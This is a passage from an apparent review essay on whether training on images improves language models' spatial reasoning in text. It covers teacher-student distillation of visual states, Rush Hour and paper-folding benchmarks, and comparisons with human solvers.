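The experiment supports the view that vision attached to a language model isn't used in its reasoning. It doesn't show that the models do worse than people, because no people took part. Given eight lines of coordinates, most people would probably draw the shapes instead of picturing them, and eight shapes would take 32 lines.

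### Training a model to predict what it would have seen

One could reply that text-only training already teaches a model all the visual structure it can use, in which case vision has nothing to add. Singh and colleagues answered this by showing that more was possible. They made two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The "teacher" received the picture and did not change. The "student" received only the program, and training adjusted it until its internal vectors resembled those of the teacher. The loss was

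L = (1 / (N·d)) Σ ‖s_n − t_n‖²

where s_n and t_n are the student's and teacher's vectors at layer n, just before the answer begins. N is the number of layers, d is the length of each vector, and the researchers first scaled all the vectors to the same length. The student thus learned to produce, from text, the state that the picture would have put it in. Neither copy received the question about counting shapes or any correct answers during this training.

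After training, the student usually did better on the text version than both the original Qwen2.5-VL and the text-only Qwen2.5. It had trained on scenes with at most four shapes, but it also improved on scenes with up to eight. The gains were large when the model received only the question and modest when it also received solved examples. The training did little damage to its other abilities, with its score on a broad test of knowledge falling from 72.5% to 70.1%.

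This shows that ordinary visual training had left something unused, but it is less clear that the student learned to visualise. The teacher's vectors contain information about how many shapes are in the picture, so a student that copies them indirectly learns the answers. The student also practised on many programs of exactly the kind in the test. A useful control would be to train a student on the same programs but have it match the vectors for the wrong pictures. Any gain it made would come from practice with the programs rather than from learning what they draw.

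Singh and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. They tested it with one 7-billion-parameter model on one artificial task, where every program comes with a perfect picture. The main comparison included larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, but all of them began as text-only models to which developers attached a vision encoder. Models trained on words and pictures from the start might behave differently.

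### Where visual training did change reasoning in words

Other experiments have found effects that Singh and colleagues did not. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) trained a small model to look up facts about objects, first in text and then in images. After the image training, accuracy on text with more objects than the model was trained on rose from 37.2% to 69.5%. The researchers traced this to a change in how the model links pieces of information. If a cup is third in a list, for example, a model could find its colour by taking the third colour or by linking the colour to the cup itself. The text-only model relied almost entirely on position. After training on images, the model relied mostly on the object's identity, and it continued to do so when the researchers reintroduced text.

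This is a large gain on a problem posed in words, but it has little to do with knowing what cups look like. Images seem to have broken a bad habit in the model, and varied enough text might do the same. The experiment's additional training could also account for part of the gain.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) comes closer to a direct contradiction. It looks for directions in a model's internal vectors that matter for spatial problems posed in words. If removing a direction ruins the model's answers to those problems but not its handling of symbols, the model must have been using that direction for spatial reasoning. Comparisons with the text-only models suggest that visual training sometimes creates such a direction and sometimes strengthens an existing one.

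The two findings may be compatible. A probe measures whether information is present in a model, while removing a direction tests whether the model uses it. If visual training mostly strengthens a structure the model had already learned from text, probes could work equally well before and after, even though the model relies on the structure more afterwards. The tasks also differ. A rough sense of layout may be enough to work out that a shop is north of a park, but not to tell a slanted rectangle from a trapezium by their coordinates. *More Than Seeing*, a controlled experiment that trained models from scratch, found that images added about 4 points on spatial questions in words. A gain that small would be easy to miss in a task that both models fail.

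Visual training can also make models worse at reasoning in words. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports that a version of LLaVA did consistently worse than Vicuna, the text-only model it was built from, on written questions about general knowledge and school science. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) found that training vision-language models on problems with images lowered their scores on written mathematics problems, though it could raise their scores on general knowledge. People don't normally get worse at algebra by looking at diagrams, so in this respect visual training makes models less human-like.

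### Models that draw while they reason

Some newer models can produce images as well as text, so they can draw intermediate steps while working on a problem. *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (2026) argues that this is a critical part of human-like reasoning that most current systems lack. It cites dual-coding theory, which holds that the mind uses both words and images, and evidence that people with aphantasia, who can't form mental images, do worse at tasks such as visual search. But people with aphantasia reason well about most things, so mental imagery can't be essential to thinking like a person.

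*MentisOculi* (Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether drawing helps on problems that people tend to solve by picturing the steps. In one, the solver predicts where the holes will be after someone folds a sheet of paper, punches it and unfolds it. In another, Rush Hour, the solver moves cars out of the way so that a red car can leave a crowded car park. The problems have five levels of difficulty, based on how many steps they take.

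Drawing pictures while reasoning did not help. Gemini 3 Pro Image, which did this, often did worse than Gemini 3 Pro, which reasoned in words. Every model scored at or below chance at the hardest level. Models that answer by generating a video never beat chance on Rush Hour. One video cost $3.20, more than 60,000 times as much as an answer in words from Gemini 2.5.

The models failed partly because they drew badly, and their errors built up from one step to the next. They also had trouble using drawings, even correct ones. When Zeller and colleagues replaced the models' drawings with correct ones, the Gemini models did much better at choosing pieces to fill an outline. But on folded-paper problems they only matched the models that reasoned in words, and on some other problems they still couldn't reliably beat chance.

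An analysis of Rush Hour compared the moves in a model's drawings with the moves it gave in words. At the easiest level, about half of the puzzles that a model solved were right in only the drawings or only the words. At higher levels, the words were right much more often than the drawings. If the drawings had guided the model's thinking, as mental images are supposed to guide ours, the two should have agreed more often.

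The same models could solve Rush Hour when they received it in words. Zeller and colleagues wrote out the position, size and angle of every car, which turned the visual puzzle into a long geometry problem. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 then did about as well as people who saw the picture. No one timed people on the written version, but the researchers describe it as exceedingly cumbersome for a human. This is the clearest case of models matching human scores with a method that people would avoid.

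Unlike the models, people also put more effort into harder puzzles. The five people in the study, all doctoral students and two of whom co-wrote the paper, spent longer on harder puzzles and still solved over 60% at the top level. Gemini 3 wrote no more at the fifth level than at the third, and its scores from pictures were similar to those of people given only 5 to 10 seconds to answer. Because the group was so small and probably better than average at such puzzles, the comparison shows what people can do but not how well they typically do. The models are about a year old, and newer ones may draw more accurately, but more accurate drawing alone would not have fixed the tested models' failure to use correct drawings.

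A drawing that a model produces and then looks at is arguably closer to a sketch on paper than to a mental image. Some systems come closer to mental imagery by inserting vectors that represent pictures into their reasoning, without drawing anything. Zeller and colleagues trained one such system, Mirage, on Rush Hour. It beat the other models on puzzles of two or three steps, but training the same model to reason only in words worked nearly as well.

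*Position* (2025), a paper subtitled "Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision", argues that models need to reason within the visual representation itself, because a model that looks once and then thinks in words loses spatial details that are hard to put into language. The results with Rush Hour fit this argument, since the models did much better when given those details in words.

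However, *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* (2026) found that models can benefit from visual reasoning steps in training without producing any when they answer. Its method, V2T, uses a teacher that reasons with images to train a model to reach the same conclusions in words. The trained model still receives a picture with the question, but it reasons only in text. It did better than both the teacher and models that had learned to reason in text without such help. Like the student that Singh and colleagues trained, it learned from pictures without having to produce them as it reasoned.
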